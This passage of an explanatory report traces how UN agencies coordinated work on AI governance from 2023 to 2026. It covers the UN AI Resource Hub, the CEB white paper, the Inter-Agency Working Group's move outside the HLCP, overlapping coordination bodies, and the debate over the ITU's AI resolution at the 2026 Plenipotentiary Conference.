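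The database had over 750 entries from more than 50 entities at its launch, and the ITU put the number at over 800 by the end of March 2026. In briefing slides, ITU (2026) gives a count of more than 785 from 55 entities. As with the report, this growth may not reflect new work, because an agency can add a project it started years ago. The database also changes continually, so totals are hard to compare over time unless someone saves dated copies. The yearly editions at least fixed each total at a known point.

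The quality of the data still depends on the people who enter it. One activity on the UN AI Resource Hub's home page was listed under the FAO, but its description was of an ITU project that pairs AI experts with practitioners in developing countries. The FAO may have been a partner, or someone may have chosen the wrong agency.

Access to contacts has also become more restricted. The Activities Report prints the names and contact details of the people responsible for projects, which the ITU considers one of its main strengths, but in the database only users with a validated UN email address can see an activity's contact person. This protects staff from unwanted messages but makes the database less useful to the government officials and researchers the ITU also wants to reach.

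## How coordination changed as AI governance became a UN priority, 2023–2026

When the HLCP and the HLCM met in October 2023 to plan rules for agencies' own use of AI, they also asked the Working Group for a white paper on global AI governance that would identify which existing UN institutions and rules could help governments manage the technology. The request drew the Working Group into a debate about who in the UN should lead on AI. Two years later, the Working Group was no longer part of the HLCP, and a new office in the UN Secretariat and a second inter-agency group were also working on AI.

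### The white paper

The Working Group, which then had over 40 members, surveyed UN entities and compiled a list of instruments, including technical standards, that deal with AI or could apply to it. The resulting *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) divides AI governance into functions such as scientific assessment, setting norms and standards, monitoring and enforcement, and helping countries develop and use AI.

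Its main conclusion is that no single kind of institution suits all these functions. The Working Group therefore recommended that the UN system continue its "networked approach", in which agencies work in their own fields and coordinate with one another. The WHO, for example, would keep dealing with AI in medicine, and the ITU with technical standards.

The Working Group also considered the UN bodies for civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, and thought that AI governance could borrow from their auditing and monitoring methods. But it warned that AI systems are decentralized. People can copy an AI model and run it on computers in many countries, which makes it harder to inspect than a nuclear plant.

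Most of the recommendations for the UN system itself extend existing work. They include presenting agencies' instruments to governments as one "toolbox", agreeing on categories for those instruments, hiring more AI experts and writing internal policies on AI. A more ambitious proposal is to set up sandboxes for developing common methods of assessing AI risks.

The agencies were reviewing their own work and, unsurprisingly, wanted the network to continue. They knew their instruments better than an outsider would, but had little reason to conclude that any agency should give up a task. They did accept that the UN system needed stronger coordination and more resources.

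The HLCP approved the white paper in March 2024, and the CEB took it up in Santiago on 2 and 3 May. A footnote in the published version records that the CEB "welcomed" the outcome, while the CEB's later summary uses the stronger word "endorsed".

### A central office or a network of agencies

The white paper was also a contribution to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts the Secretary-General had appointed. The advisory body's final report of September 2024 differed from the white paper on organization, finding the UN's work on AI fragmented and proposing a small AI office in the Secretariat.

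A central office would have some clear advantages. The Working Group relied on the ITU and UNESCO for resources, and both run their own AI programmes, so they have an interest in who gets a new task. An office under the Secretary-General would have less reason to favour either. It would also give governments one place to ask for help, and its staff could work on coordination full-time.

On the other hand, the agencies have most of the expertise, and governments have given them the mandates. Like the CEB, a Secretariat office could not direct them, and it would have to recruit specialists in many fields or borrow them from the agencies. A small office could easily add meetings for the agencies without improving coordination.

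If agencies duplicate one another's work because they don't know about each other's projects, a good database and regular meetings may be enough to prevent it. A database will not stop agencies that know about the overlap but are competing for the same donors. A small office would not control their budgets, but it could bring the conflict to the Secretary-General, who could raise it with the agency heads on the CEB.

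Governments chose something between the two in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the UN's Pact for the Future. In paragraph 72, they proposed an office to help coordinate digital work across the UN system and cooperate closely with existing mechanisms. The Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) now has this role. It covers digital technology in general, whereas the advisory body had wanted an office for AI.

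### How the Working Group left the HLCP

The HLCP met in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024, two weeks after governments adopted the Compact. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, presented a 12-month plan for the Working Group. Lamanauskas described it as transitional because governments were still discussing how to carry out the Compact.

Members supported the plan but asked how the Working Group would relate to the proposed office, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). They also thought the plan was too much for one year. Some suggested that the Working Group concentrate on coordination within the UN and leave operational work and engagement with governments to other forums. The HLCP extended the Working Group for 12 months and asked for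 a revised proposal.

The revision took up much of the extension. After two rounds of consultation, the HLCP approved the new plan in March 2025, about five months into the extension. The committee met again on 1 and 2 April, and its chair, Inger Andersen, told members that the Working Group would not receive another extension.

Guterres had advised during the consultations that it would be logical to work through ODET and the Working Group on Digital Technologies, a separate inter-agency group that helps carry out the Compact. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-ninth session* (2025) calls his view "advice" and, two sentences later, "instructions". Guterres has little power over the agencies, but he evidently had more over a group that reported to a CEB committee.

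The official reason was that the HLCP's groups are temporary and deal with internal coordination. This was consistent with the committee's practice, since in Madrid it had noted the closure of two other groups, on data governance and future generations. But those groups had finished their tasks, while HLCP members still wanted coordination on AI. The new arrangements under the Compact therefore probably explain the timing better than the official reason does.

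The Working Group's mandate ended at the HLCP's session in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. Lamanauskas and UNESCO's Max Kendrick presented the group's final report and proposed that the group become a stand-alone mechanism outside the HLCP. They would write its terms of reference in consultation with UN entities. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) records strong support for the proposal, and several members offered to contribute.

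The committee formally decided only to take note of the final report and end the mandate. It did not set up a successor or approve any rules for one. Moving a group outside the HLCP was not unusual, though. At the same session, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime presented plans for a coordination mechanism on organized crime, also outside the committee.

### What "stable" means

The CEB and the ITU describe the Working Group's status differently. The CEB dates the group from 2020 to 2025 and says its mandate under the HLCP has concluded. According to the ITU's web page *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, the group is entering its sixth year and has become a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat.

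Both accounts can be true, since the CEB describes the committee's mandate and the ITU describes the group of agencies that carried on. But the ITU's wording makes the change sound like a promotion, and it is hard to judge how stable the arrangement is because the ITU's page gives no terms of reference or budget. In 2024 the two agencies promised dedicated resources and invited others to contribute, so the Working Group may still depend mainly on those two. By March 2026 the ITU had requested additional funding for its AI activities as a whole, but the report with that request did not list a share for the Working Group.

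Membership seems to have grown, from over 50 entities in December 2025 to over 60 in March 2026 by the ITU's count. The ITU does not say how many of them take an active part.

Leaving the HLCP allows the Working Group to do more for governments, whereas under the committee it had to stay close to internal coordination. But the HLCP reviewed the group's plans, told it to choose fewer tasks and required a final report. If no other body takes over this oversight, the ITU and UNESCO will largely be supervising themselves.

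### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments had already found a new use for the Working Group. In August 2025, after Andersen's notice but before the mandate ended, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. It set the terms for two new bodies:

- the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which brings together experts to assess the evidence on AI
- the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to manage the technology

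The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on capacities across the UN system, including those of the Working Group. The resolution therefore gave the ITU and UNESCO a good argument for keeping the Working Group but provided no new money to run it.

The ITU, UNESCO and ODET form a joint secretariat for the Panel and the Dialogue, with support from the Secretary-General's office. The ITU helped select the Panel's members and used the Working Group to coordinate with other UN entities. The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and planned to meet in person in Madrid in April.

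The Working Group also helped prepare the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had to settle its topics, structure and programme. They consulted governments directly and held other sessions for companies, researchers and civil society, some alongside an AI summit in India. UN entities gave their views through the Working Group.

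This is a sensible use of an inter-agency group, because the organizers could hear from dozens of entities in one consultation. The ITU's March account mentions the consultation but none of the resulting proposals, so it is unclear how much the consultation changed the Dialogue.

The Dialogue opened a week that also included the AI for Good summit and, at the same time, the WSIS Forum, an annual UN meeting on digital development. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives a figure of over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but this covers the whole week, not just the Dialogue.

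### Mapping training and other support

In resolution 80/173, which concluded a 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the General Assembly gave the Working Group the more specific task of mapping the UN's initiatives for building AI capacity. According to the ITU, the resolution also provides for AI fellowships and research programmes.

The UN AI Resource Hub is a starting point, but a list of projects cannot show what countries lack. The ITU runs a course called "AI governance in practice", which covers basic concepts, ethics, cybersecurity and law. Participants use it to draft five-year plans for governing AI. The ITU has also taught "AI for the Public Sector" with UNESCO, with another round planned for Nairobi in May 2026.

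The two courses may suit different officials, or they may overlap. A useful mapping would compare their content, participants and cost, and identify countries that neither reaches. In 2024, HLCP members made a similar request for a capacity-building plan that considered target audiences and budgets.

### Overlapping groups

By early 2026 several bodies were coordinating the UN's work on AI or on digital technology more broadly:

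| Body | Led by | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group | ITU and UNESCO | Information exchange and joint work on AI across the UN system |
| ODET | UN Secretariat | Coordination on digital technologies |
| Working Group on Digital Technologies | ITU and ODET | Follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, through five sub-groups |
| AI sub-group of the Working Group on Digital Technologies | ITU, ODET and UNESCO | Follow-up to the Compact's provisions on AI |
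| Joint secretariat | ITU, ODET and UNESCO | Support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |

The ITU helps lead every body in the table except ODET. This should make open conflict between these bodies less likely, but it also means that much of the coordination consists of the same three organizations meeting in different bodies. An FAO official with a proposal on AI in farming could take it to the Working Group, the AI sub-group or the joint secretariat, and would deal with the ITU and UNESCO each time.

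The Working Group and the AI sub-group are the hardest to tell apart. In April 2025 Andersen expected coordination to continue mainly through the sub-group, but both continued, and the ITU reported in December 2025 that they regularly met jointly. The sub-group has the narrower task of following up the Compact, while the Working Group also maintains the UN AI Resource Hub and has a longer record.

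Merging them would save meetings, but ODET would then probably expect to formally share leadership of the combined group. Keeping them separate lets the agencies retain a forum they run themselves, but it is expensive while budgets are falling and agencies are cutting posts and considering merging functions.

In October 2025, HLCP members recognized the risk of overlap and asked that AI work complement the work of ODET, the UN International Computing Centre and the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. They also discussed contributing to a review of the UN's global coordination bodies, part of Guterres's wider reform programme. That review would be a good time to decide whether the UN needs both AI groups.

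### The ITU's own mandate on AI

Because the ITU provides half of the Working Group's secretariat, decisions by the ITU's member states can affect the group directly. Their main text on AI is Resolution 214, which they adopted in Bucharest in 2022. ITU conferences passed two more AI resolutions, one on standards in 2024 and one on development in 2025. Both recognize the Working Group's work, as does a decision by UNESCO's Executive Board. The Working Group therefore has some government backing outside the HLCP, although this recognition does not fund staff.

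In November 2026 the ITU held its Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making body, which meets every four years, in Doha. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes major changes to Resolution 214 that the United States proposed before the conference. The proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The United States had helped propose the original resolution in 2022. Rutkowski considered the five other proposals, from Australia and from groups of countries in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Arab world, modest.

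Such a ban would have been a serious problem for the Working Group, because the ITU could hardly have kept leading a group that wrote ethical principles and a white paper on governance. It could hardly have served in the secretariat of the Global Dialogue either.

Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its official decisions, the Final Acts. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, governments agreed to promote AI standards for security and interoperability and to build technical expertise in developing countries. The ITU already works on these subjects, and this agreement does not settle how far it may work on governance or ethics. The ITU announced "consensus on AI" on its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* page on 27 November, but only authorized ITU users could open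 the provisional Final Acts.

At the conference, member states also re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as ITU Secretary-General and chose Adel Darwish as Deputy Secretary-General. Lamanauskas held the deputy post when he and Kendrick proposed the stand-alone mechanism.
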